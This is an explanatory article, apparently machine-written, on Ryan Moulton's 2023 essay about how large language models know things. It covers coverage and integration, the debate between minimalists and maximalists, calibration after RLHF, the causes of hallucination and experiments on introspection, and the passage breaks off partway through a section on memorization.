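# Ryan Moulton's essay "The many ways that digital minds can know" (2023)

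## What dispute did the essay enter, and who wrote it?

"The many ways that digital minds can know" is an essay about what large language models (LLMs) know. Ryan Moulton, an engineer at Google, published it on his blog in 2023. An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known product built on an LLM, in November 2022. By the following summer, people were arguing, often angrily, about whether such systems understood anything.

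Ryan Moulton's essay *The Many Ways that Digital Minds Can Know* entered a dispute between minimalist claims, which credit LLMs with very little, and maximalist claims, which credit them with very much. When he announced the essay on The Motte, an online discussion forum, Moulton wrote that both were true. He thought they were compatible because a model's knowledge varies in what he called coverage, how much text the model has absorbed, and integration, how far that text has come together into one coherent model. This account of his argument is based on his summary in that announcement, not on the essay's full text.

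### How developers train a language model

Developers first collect text, most of it from the web, and split it into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. A token is often a word or part of one. The developers then set up a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random, so the network's first predictions are useless.

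Training consists of one step, repeated an enormous number of times. The training software feeds the network a stretch of real text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then looks up the token that actually came next and works out a penalty, the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{actual next token})$$

The loss is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms) if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. The software uses calculus to work out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, then nudges each one in that direction. After training on hundreds of billions of tokens, the model predicts well enough to write fluent prose by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text. To make a chatbot, companies usually train the model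 further by having people rate its answers and shifting the parameters towards the answers they prefer.

This procedure does not determine how the network gets its predictions right, because a network can match the examples in its training data in more than one way. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, a talk on the theory of neural networks, describes training in general as tuning the parameters until the network's output comes close to a target function, which can be observed only partly, through the examples in the data.

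A network can memorize training examples, which here means storing particular examples so that it can reproduce them. Often this is the only way to predict the text correctly. No rule implies that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, so a network that has to predict the name must have stored the fact somewhere in its parameters. The same is true of birth dates, song lyrics and the standard wording of software licences, all of which appear repeatedly on the web.

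A network can also find a rule that lets it generalize, meaning that it gives correct answers on cases that were not in the training data. Addition shows why training can favor this. The web contains "2 + 2 = 4" many times, but most pairs of five-digit numbers appear seldom or never. A network that only stored the sums it had seen could not answer new ones, while a network whose parameters carried out addition would get them all right and need far less space. Because the loss falls whenever predictions improve, by whatever means, next-token prediction rewards both memorization and generalization, and a single model can do a lot of both.

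In an experiment from early 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues observed a network move from memorizing answers to computing them by a general rule. They trained the network, which was far smaller than an LLM, on addition that wraps around at 113, the way hours wrap around on a clock. It soon answered the sums in its training data almost perfectly but kept failing the ones held back for testing, as a network that had only memorized answers would. Much later in training, its errors on the held-back sums fell too. When the researchers examined the network's internal workings, they found that it was converting each number into a rotation around a circle and adding the rotations, a method that works for every pair of numbers. Nobody had programmed it to do so. The result is clear, but it concerns a toy problem and doesn't show how much of a model trained on the whole web works by rules of this kind.

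### The minimalist case

The minimalists' most famous phrase, "stochastic parrots", comes from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats speech without knowing what the words mean. They argue that training data contains the form of language (strings of words) without the things those words refer to or the intentions of the people who wrote them. A system that fits the form well will write fluently, but in their view fluency is poor evidence of understanding, because readers are used to finding a speaker's meaning behind fluent text and will find one whether or not the system has any.

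The computer scientist Murray Shanahan made a similar argument in 2022, using a concrete example. Suppose we ask an LLM who first walked on the Moon. According to Shanahan, we are really asking the model which words are most likely to follow that wording in the vast public body of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions, so a correct answer does not show that the model knows anything about the Moon.

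In *The New Yorker* in February 2023, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by throwing away detail, so the picture on the screen is partly a plausible reconstruction. Chiang argued that an LLM does the same to text. Unlike the parrot, this comparison explains why a model can be right in outline and wrong in particulars, and why its inventions look just like its facts. It has also proved useful in practice. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about LLMs, advised users to develop a feel for which questions are detailed enough for the loss to matter. His example was a request for the starting files of a project for one specific circuit board and display. He recommended giving the model a correct example to work from, rather than expecting it to remember one.

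Chiang saw that compression could also support the other side. The best way to compress a file containing a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store those, which would amount to understanding them. He doubted that GPT-3 had done so, because its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, to about ten percent for sums of five-digit numbers. That was a fair reading of GPT-3, but it made his case depend on arithmetic accuracy, which a later model could improve.

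Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, objected to treating an LLM as a mind at all. Their June 2023 essay in *The Economist* took up a popular joke that every LLM is a shoggoth, one of H. P. Lovecraft's shapeless monsters. Shalizi (2023), in *On Shoggothim*, agreed with the joke on the grounds that an LLM simplifies the chaos of human writing on the web into something usable, and so belongs with much older "monsters" that do the same with human minds: markets, corporations and states. Borrowing a term from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Shalizi called LLMs cultural technologies, closer to library catalogs than to individual minds. This view is minimalist only about the model's own understanding, since it groups LLMs with major inventions like the market and the state. Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, described the parrot and the cultural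 technology as two reactions to the discovery that imitating huge collections of text and images worked better than looking for a core of pure intelligence. In Underwood's account, the people who said "parrot" felt cheated by that discovery, while Farrell, Gopnik and Shalizi were more interested than disappointed.

The minimalists found it hard to explain how a model could solve problems it had apparently never seen. In 2022 Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google gave a large model extra training on technical writing and tested it on MATH, a set of difficult competition-style problems. It solved about half. To check for memorization, the researchers searched the training data for the hundred problems on which the model did best, and found none of them. They changed the wording and the numbers in some problems, and the score held up. They also compared the model's solutions with the official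 ones, and the two did not resemble each other except when the answers were very short. These checks rule out simple parroting, at least for those problems, but the model may still have reused the outline of a solution to a similar problem.

Another result from 2022 bore on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's frequent complaint that LLMs have no models of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Inside it they found a representation of the board, and when they altered that representation, the network's predictions of the next move changed to match the altered position. Although an Othello board is a very small world, a system that learned only from strings of symbols had built a model of what the symbols described, which some minimalists had argued could not happen.

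### The maximalist case

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper argued that an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Any published test might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers made up their own tasks. In one they asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams. The result was crude but recognizable. They then deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to restore it, and the model put it in the right place. A model that had only stored a drawing would have had trouble doing this, because it requires knowing which lines of code make up the head.

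The maximalists' best evidence was breadth. A single surprising success might be luck or come from an obscure web page in the training data, but Bubeck and colleagues reported successes in mathematics, programming, law, medicine and more, often on tasks that combined several fields. Maximalists also answered the charge that an LLM "just" predicts the next word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote early in 2023 that the description was true but proved less than people thought, since animals are in the same sense "just" built to survive and reproduce, and remarkable things have come of it. The analogy shows that training for a simple goal can produce complex abilities, but finding out which abilities a particular model has takes evidence about that model.

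The maximalists also had trouble, because some impressive results disappeared when researchers slightly changed the tests. Michal Kosinski reported in early 2023 that a version of GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief tasks, in which one must work out what somebody wrongly believes. In a typical task, a bag contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate", and a person who has not looked inside reads the label. Tomer Ullman then altered such stories slightly, for instance by making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. The model often still answered as though the bag were opaque. Millière and Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that false-belief tasks were almost certainly in GPT-3's training data, so its original score may have owed more to familiarity than to any grasp of other minds.

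Later in 2023, Roberts and colleagues found evidence that GPT-4's training data had included solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming competition. On problems missing from that data, GPT-4 did much worse than its reported results suggested. OpenAI had not disclosed what was in the data, so outsiders could not look up whether a task was new to the model. The same doubt applies to the unicorn drawing, though less strongly than to a published exam.

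Both sides had examples, but neither side's examples could settle the dispute. Millière and Buckner explained the deadlock with a distinction from linguistics between performance, what a system does on a given occasion, and competence, its underlying ability. A model may score well by using memorized patterns, so a good score does not prove competence. Mistakes do not prove that a model lacks the ability either, since competent people make them when they are tired or distracted. Saying that an LLM only predicts tokens or multiplies matrices cannot explain why it succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, because the description is true in both cases. Millière and Buckner concluded that memorization alone could not account for everything LLMs did, and that progress would depend on studying the models' internal mechanisms.

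### Moulton and the occasion for the essay

Moulton had spent his career on Google's search engine when he wrote the essay. On the technology forum Hacker News, where he writes as moultano, his profile read: "I work at Google trying to make your search results not suck." Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication, reported in May 2025 that he had worked on Google's ranking algorithms for more than 18 years. This background was useful for comparing kinds of knowledge in machines, because a search engine holds a vast amount of text but does very little to reconcile one page with another.

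Moulton was already known for an earlier essay on neural networks, *Why Deep Learning Works Even Though It Shouldn't*. In it he argued that with billions of parameters to adjust, almost any random starting point is close to a good solution, and training nearly always has some direction left in which to improve. Bigger and deeper models therefore keep getting better even without more data, although traditional statistics would predict failure. He presented himself as a non-expert writing down intuitions that specialists shared in conversation but rarely published because they could not prove them rigorously. A reader in the discussion of moultano's post recommended his fiction and his early experiments with image generators as well as his technical work.

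The new essay was online by the first days of July 2023. Moulton announced it on The Motte, which numbers its threads in order. His thread, number 566, falls between *Culture War Roundup for the week of July 3, 2023* (number 565) and *Wellness Wednesday for July 5, 2023* (number 569), so it was posted between the 3rd and the 5th. The subject was widely discussed that week. On July 4, *Artificial General Intelligence remains a distant dream despite LLM boom* (Clark, 2023) reported that cognitive scientists were questioning the bold claims of OpenAI and Microsoft. Investors had just valued Inflection AI, a year-old company, at $4 billion.

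Moulton wrote on The Motte, as moultano, that he had been arguing about LLMs for several years and kept "having to recreate from scratch" the same arguments each time the subject came up somewhere new. He put them into one long post so that he could stop doing this, and he hoped it would give people a more useful way of thinking about LLMs.

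## How does the essay describe what a model knows?

Moulton treats an LLM as a mind made of text. Such minds can vary in coverage (how much text they have absorbed) and integration (how far they have unified that text into a coherent model). In his announcement of the essay, posted as moultano, he wrote that a search engine has high coverage and low integration, an individual person has low coverage and high integration, and LLMs are somewhere between the two.

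### Coverage

A rough calculation (not Moulton's) shows how much more text a model covers than a person. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words over 20 years. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. English text usually has about three words for every four tokens, so this is around 11 trillion words, or 50,000 times the person's total. The daily figure is a guess, but if it were tripled, the model's total would still be more than 15,000 times the person's.

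"Absorbed" could mean either read or kept. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes in a common storage format. Its training text, at roughly four bytes per token, would take up about 60 terabytes, some 75 times as much, so the model can't have kept all of it word for word. A search engine stores the pages it indexes, so it keeps nearly everything it reads. If coverage means text kept, an LLM covers much less than a search engine that has read the same pages.

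A person has low coverage only because Moulton measures coverage of text. People also learn a great deal without words, such as how heavy a full kettle feels or how close a car can get before it is unsafe to cross the road.

### Integration

Addition illustrates integration well, although this example is also not Moulton's. There are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose a teacher picks 5,000 of them at random, gives them to several students with the answers filled in, and keeps the other 5,000 for a test.

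One student memorizes the list, while another works out the rule for adding digits and carrying. The second student adds the last digits, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries a 1 if the result is ten or more, then adds the tens digits and any carried 1. For 47 + 38, 7 + 8 makes 15, so the student writes 5 and carries 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 85.

A student could also do something in between by memorizing the list and noticing that the order of the numbers never matters. If 38 + 47 is missing from the list, this student can look for 47 + 38, which will be there about half the time.

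| How the student answers | The 5,000 sums given | The 5,000 sums held back |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the list | All correct | None correct, except by lucky guesses |
| Recalls the list and swaps the numbers if necessary | All correct | About half correct |
| Uses the digit-and-carry rule | All correct | All correct |

All three students studied the same 5,000 sums, so they have the same coverage and differ only in integration. The student who swaps the numbers shows why it makes sense to treat integration as a matter of degree. The list also contains plenty of evidence for the full rule. Of the 10,000 sums, 100 have the last digits 7 and 8, in that order, so about 50 of those will be on the list. The rule also takes less space to store, since it needs only the 100 sums of single digits and an instruction about carrying. With one more step, it works for three-digit numbers.

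More coverage can hide a lack of integration. If the teacher handed out all 10,000 sums, a student who memorized them would get every question in that range right, and the teacher would have to ask for a sum outside it, such as 312 + 459, to find out who knew the rule. People testing GPT-4 in 2023 had a harder time because they didn't know which questions were in its training data.

### Why both sides could be right

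Moulton's claim that the minimalists and the maximalists were both right makes sense if a single model has integrated some of its text and only stored the rest. When GPT-4 names the capital of Burkina Faso, it recalls a fact it could not have worked out, and the minimalist description fits quite well. When it puts the horn back on its drawing of a unicorn, the maximalist description fits better. Neither example refutes the other side unless that side claimed to describe everything the model does.

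This works for claims about what models can do, which is how Moulton framed the dispute, but less well for some of the arguments minimalists actually made. Even if a model unified every sentence on the web into one consistent whole, the objection from Bender, Gebru and colleagues would be just as strong, because it concerns what text leaves out. Farrell and Shalizi would presumably object to calling an LLM a mind in the first place. So Moulton's two measures can settle arguments about how much a model has learned from text, but not about whether learning from text alone amounts to understanding.

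### Different tasks for different minds

The point moultano called most important is that every position between the search engine and the person is useful for some kind of task. Low integration is therefore not always a defect. A lawyer looking up a contract clause needs it exactly as written, and if two versions contradict each other, the lawyer needs to see both. A system that blended them into one sensible clause would do harm. Deciding which version the parties meant to sign is a job for a person who can combine the documents with everything else known about the deal.

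An LLM suits questions that draw on several subjects without needing exact detail from any of them, such as why a Portuguese cake recipe calls for so much baking soda. Willison made a similar distinction when he called an LLM a lossy encyclopedia, one that lost detail in compression, and said his circuit-board request was more of a question for a lossless one. His advice to supply a correct example also makes sense in Moulton's terms, because the exact text comes from a source that has kept it and the model provides the integration needed to adapt it.

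### Two axes or one spectrum?

In his summary, Moulton introduces coverage and integration as two axes, but in the next sentence he calls the search engine and the person extreme points on "that spectrum". With two axes, a mind can be high on both measures or low on both, whereas moving along this spectrum means gaining integration while losing coverage. Moulton's three cases do lie roughly on a line from high coverage and low integration to low coverage and high integration. That could be because the two qualities trade off against each other, or just because he chose those three cases.

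There are reasons to expect a trade-off. Reconciling documents gets harder as they pile up, because any two might contradict each other. A thousand documents make about 500,000 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. People have limited time, so the more of it they spend reading, the less they have for working out how things fit together. A neural network has a fixed number of parameters, and the number of unrelated facts it can store is roughly proportional to that number. The parameters it uses to store facts such as birth dates are mostly unavailable for other uses.

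In cases like the addition example, however, coverage and integration help each other. A network that replaces a table of 10,000 sums with a short rule frees up space to store more facts, and more text gives a network more examples from which to find a rule. A developer who trains a bigger model on more text could therefore raise both coverage and integration. The trade-off is probably real for a mind of fixed size learning facts that have no pattern, but much weaker for subjects with rules.

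A mind in the corner where both are high would have read as much as a search engine indexes and connected it as well as a careful person does. It would find connections across all of published science like the one the information scientist Don Swanson found in 1986. Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner, while another reported unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson put their findings together and suggested fish oil as a treatment.

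Moulton's practical point depends on the high-high corner being empty. If more coverage always means less integration, then a search engine, an LLM and a person will each be the best choice for something. A mind that was high on both could do the work of all three, and the only reasons to use anything else would be cost, speed and the need for exact wording. The low-low corner matters less, but it includes phrasebooks, which tourists find useful.

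### What does a model unify?

The phrase "unified into a coherent model" doesn't specify what the model is unifying or what that would look like inside a neural network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) answer both questions in detail in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the internal calculations by which a network produces its output. Like Moulton, they want to move beyond the yes-or-no question of whether LLMs understand. They also start from a similar idea, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding according to what the model connects.

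Conceptual understanding connects different mentions of the same thing. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that the network has learned to use for a particular thing, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the network is representing that thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the bridge was mentioned in different languages, described without being named, or shown in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the model was using the feature, since changing a by-product of its calculations would not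 have changed the answer.

Beckmann and Queloz use the term "state-of-the-world understanding" for connecting features to form facts. In a simplified version of their example, a large parameter links the feature for the bridge to a feature for being in San Francisco, so the model also has access to the bridge's location whenever the bridge feature is active. Facts of this kind stay fixed after training. The Othello network did something more demanding, because it updated its picture of the board with each move.

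Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock-style addition, which went from memorizing sums to computing them. They stress that the switch happened consistently only when the researchers added a penalty for large parameters, which made it harder for the network to keep a large store of memorized answers. This helps to explain why a network would integrate anything. At least in that network, integration depended on pressure to be simple as well as on the data.

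The two accounts disagree about stored facts. On Moulton's measures, a model that has learned that Marie Curie was a physicist and nothing more about her has gained a little coverage. Beckmann and Queloz would count this as a modest kind of understanding if the model stores the fact as a link between features, but not if it has only learned that the word "physicist" tends to follow "Marie Curie was a". The difference matters because a link between features can help with questions in other words or other languages, while a memorized string helps only when the wording is close. Beckmann and Queloz's account is better here because it explains how one fact can be well or badly integrated, which is difficult to do if integration only describes the whole body of text.

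Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish understanding that a model gained in training from the ability to find a new rule while answering a question. They call the first crystallized and the second fluid, borrowing terms psychologists use for human intelligence. Moulton's integration corresponds to the crystallized kind, because it concerns text that a mind has already absorbed. A model could have integrated its training data well and still struggle with a puzzle whose rule wasn't in that data.

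### Can anyone measure integration?

The most serious weakness in Moulton's scheme is that integration has no obvious unit, whereas coverage can be measured in tokens. Without a measure of integration, one can explain any result after the fact by saying that the model had integrated the subject if it solved the problem and hadn't if it failed. Predicting a result requires knowing how well the model has integrated the subject before testing it.

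The addition example suggests measuring integration by the model's score on cases it has not seen. Even when testers know which cases those are, a high score need not mean that the model has unified anything. Beckmann and Queloz describe how one version of Claude adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and another that it ends in 95. Together they produce 95. The method works for sums the model has never seen, so it would score as highly integrated on a test of unseen sums. But it is a collection of tricks that happen to agree, and someone who took "unified into a coherent model" literally would rate it lower than the digit-and-carry rule.

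Another possible estimate of a model's integration is the share of its work done by parameters that matter for many different inputs rather than only a few. Work by Merullo and colleagues, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss, suggests that this difference roughly separates reusable skills from recitation. The estimate would be crude, since a parameter could matter for many inputs because it supports a common shortcut.

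Either kind of measure would probably give different results for different subjects. A model that gets every unseen sum right and every unseen chess problem wrong has the same average as one that gets half of each right, but the first is the better choice for arithmetic. People, too, can have a deep grasp of tax law and a jumble of half-remembered facts about nutrition. Beckmann and Queloz call an LLM a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and argue that the useful question is which mechanisms it relies on for a given task, rather than where LLMs in general belong. On that view, Moulton's single intermediate point for LLMs is an average over very different mechanisms.

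The mix can change within a single task. The Othello network seemed to rely less on its picture of the board in the last few moves of a game, possibly because simple shortcuts were good enough by then. A model can also have a well-integrated skill and fail to use it. Researchers have found a mechanism in LLMs that follows the logical form of an argument. Other mechanisms respond to the argument's content, and they can override the logical one when an argument is valid but has absurd premises, such as that all apples are "vegetations" and all "vegetations" are institutions. The model then becomes less likely to accept the conclusion. A low score on such arguments would suggest that the model had never learned the logic, even though it has a mechanism for it.

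## How did readers respond, and what did they think was missing?

The readers who replied to Moulton at The Motte mostly liked the essay, but one thought it left out how much a system knows about itself. The short discussion that followed raised questions about confidence and error that researchers have since tested.

### How the essay spread

One reader told moultano that the post put the problem in terms both sides could understand, and urged him to share it on LessWrong, a forum whose members write a lot about AI. The reader added that a well-read audience might already know parts of it. moultano replied that he had never posted on LessWrong and didn't know its norms, though he thought its members would be interested. The reader also nominated the post for The Motte's roundup of good contributions, but the *Quality Contributions Report for July 2023* (2023) does not list moultano.

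moultano thought the essay could get to the top of Hacker News but worried that its title wasn't catchy enough to lift it off the page of new submissions. He later added "Ok nevermind, it made it" and joked that he should have asked an LLM for a better title. The remark suggests that the essay reached the front page, but it doesn't tell us how high it climbed or how many people read it.

### The proposal to add reflectivity

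The main criticism came from a commenter on Moulton's post, who proposed a further measure, reflectivity, or how much a system knows about its own operation. By this standard, even a search engine has a little reflectivity, since it can display an outage page or return its own help pages as results. The commenter suggested that a lack of reflectivity was a big part of what held LLMs back and made them hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. The commenter thought an LLM might be confident or uncertain but could not act differently depending on which it was.

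*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that fits this description. The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Coverage can explain why the model lacked the right date, but neither of Moulton's measures explains why it gave a date at all.

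### Did preference training damage GPT-4's calibration?

A second reader blamed the problem partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings that helps turn a model into a chatbot. This reader said GPT-4 had been well calibrated before RLHF and badly calibrated afterwards. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% chance should be correct.

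OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports the main claim. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each answer letter (A, B, C or D). They grouped these probabilities into bands and checked how often the answers in each band were right. The probabilities closely matched the share of correct answers before post-training (the stage that includes RLHF), but matched significantly less well after it.

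However, the reader wrongly described the test as though OpenAI had asked GPT-4 how sure it was. The researchers read the probabilities from the network's output, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 could have told a user how likely it was to be right. The reader also said that the trained model claimed to be unable to answer when it had a 30% chance of being right. The result doesn't support this either, because the test offered only four letters as answers.

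OpenAI also found that GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions was about the same before and after RLHF. This suggests that RLHF made the model's confidence a worse guide to what it knew without much changing its knowledge, though the comparison is loose because the exams and the calibration test used different questions.

Other models show the same problem. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares four training methods. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, produced the worst calibration, and further fine-tuning improved it. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a way to correct a model's confidence using its pre-trained version, without changing any parameters. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (August 2026) still treats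 altered confidence as a normal effect of preference training that developers need to repair.

The second reader had heard that human raters caused the damage by preferring complete certainty to honest hedging. That is plausible, but OpenAI's calibration test can't confirm it because it compares the model only before and after all of post-training.

### Can developers train a model to be uncertain?

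A third reader couldn't see how anyone would train for uncertainty, because whether a model is sure of something depends on what it knows at that moment, and no training text records that. Teaching a model to notice its own mistakes also seemed to require first teaching it to make them.

For the probabilities inside the network, ordinary next-token training already solves this problem. Suppose a model meets many questions on which its favorite answer is right 70% of the time. If it gives that answer probability $q$ and everything else $1-q$, and we treat "everything else" as a single alternative, its average loss is

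$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

This comes to 1.39 if $q$ is 0.99 and reaches its minimum, 0.61, if $q$ is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the probability towards the true success rate, although nobody has labeled any question as uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that if scaling all of a model's higher probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss, training has not reached a minimum. RLHF uses a different objective, so it can undo the match between probability and success rate.

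The third reader's doubt still applies to confidence stated in words. A network can give an answer a probability of 0.7 without ever writing "I'm about 70% sure", and the reader thought examples of that sentence would be hard to construct. A user called faul_sname replied that developers could teach a model to spot errors in any text and, separately, to recognize which text was its own, and that neither lesson would reward it for making mistakes. faul_sname also thought a model could judge its confidence much more easily after working through a problem than before.

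### What a probe found inside LLaMA

faul_sname also recommended a paper that had appeared a few weeks earlier. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, asked whether a network could hold information about what is true while writing something false. Kenneth Li had also led the Othello experiment, and this one used a similar tool, a probe.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers inside a network while leaving the network itself unchanged. The researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to tempt people and models into common misconceptions. They paired the questions with true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 pairs, and ran each pair through LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters. At the last token, they recorded the numbers coming out of each attention head, a component that moves information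 between tokens. For each head they trained a probe of the form

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x)$$

$x$ is the list of numbers from the head, and $\theta$ is a list of weights that the probe learns. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and the sigmoid function turns the total into a probability that the answer is true. The researchers trained each probe on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.

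Li and colleagues reported a 40% difference between the accuracy of a probe and that of the model's written answers. Another reader in the thread took this as a sign that developers could read a model's "internal belief" and use it as a training signal. The number needs careful interpretation, because judging a ready-made answer is easier than producing one. The researchers also split the question-answer pairs at random, so a probe could train on one answer to a question and be tested on another. Finally, a probe can find information that the network never uses.

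They addressed that last worry in their next experiment. While a model was writing, they shifted the numbers in selected heads in the direction associated with true answers. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the truthfulness score from 32.5% to 65.1%, so the information could affect what the model wrote. Larger shifts made the answers less helpful. These results concern popular misconceptions, where the true answer is often in the training data. They may not apply to an obscure birthday, which the model may never have learned.

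### Does a lack of self-knowledge cause hallucination?

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, offer a different explanation for those obscure facts. They prove that, for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, a model fresh from next-token training has an error rate of at least roughly

$$\text{share of facts seen exactly once} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. (The full bound subtracts two further terms, which are small when there are many possible wrong answers and a lot of training data.) If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share seen once matters because it is a good estimate of how much the model hasn't seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

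This result complicates the second reader's diagnosis, because good calibration doesn't prevent hallucination. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays is perfectly calibrated, but if it picks one as its answer, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. To avoid the error, it has to decline to answer when it is uncertain. The reader who proposed reflectivity described this failure more accurately.

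Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have an incentive to teach it to guess. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 95% sure then gains half a point on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would lose a point on average and should abstain.

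A model might hallucinate despite having usable information about its own uncertainty, because its training rewarded guessing. The argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both scoring systems to measure how much hallucination the usual one causes. Their explanation is also compatible with the reader's, since training that always rewards guessing would do little to teach a model to act on its confidence.

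### Can a model report on its own state?

Calibration is only a small part of knowing how one operates. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested something closer to the reader's definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first published in 2025). This is difficult to test because LLMs are trained on many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts, so they can produce convincing ones without examining anything.

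Lindsey avoided this problem by planting a "thought" in a model and asking about it. Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity when it was asked about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activity when it was asked about other words. Lindsey added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say yes and name the concept. It also had to report the injection before using the word, because otherwise it might have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

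Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and location, and never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. The patterns also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push towards agreement. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, then remarked that the ocean was calm. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same kind of test, with a prompt that tells the model to expect no injection in half the trials.

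Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to the third reader's question about noticing mistakes. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it answered that the word was intentional. The model was apparently checking the word against a record of its previous state, rather than just judging whether the word suited the conversation.

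### Is reflectivity a third measure?

Some self-knowledge fits within Moulton's scheme. An LLM can learn from text that it is a neural network and that models like it invent references. Connecting those facts with everything else it knows is a form of integration, though the subject is unusual. The search engine's help pages are also self-knowledge of the kind that fits the scheme.

Knowledge of one's current state is different, because no text contains it. Claude couldn't learn from training data which pattern Lindsey had just injected, and GPT-4 couldn't learn from it how likely its next answer was to be right. Lindsey makes the same distinction by requiring that a model's report change when its internal state changes. A model that correctly calls itself a neural network because it learned to say so doesn't meet that requirement.

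Reflectivity in this stricter sense should be a separate category alongside coverage and integration, because a mind can know a subject thoroughly and still misjudge how well it knows it. It probably isn't a single quantity, though. Post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse, but Lindsey found that some post-trained Claude models showed a net ability to detect injected thoughts, while models without post-training showed none. The models came from different companies and the tests differed, but the results suggest that post-training can weaken one kind of self-knowledge and bring out another.

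## What have later experiments shown about memorization and integration?

Since 2023, researchers have measured how much a network can store, found facts that LLMs can use in one direction but not the other, and changed single concepts inside a model to see which answers change. These studies bear on both of Moulton's measures, though none was designed to test his essay.

### What happens when a model runs out of room?

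*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization by how much a trained model helps to compress its training data. If a model gives a token probability $p$, recording that token with the model's help takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token picked at random from a list of 2,048 takes 11 bits to record without a model. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, recording it takes only 1 bit. Random tokens follow no rule that the model could have learned, so it must have memorized the other 10 bits.

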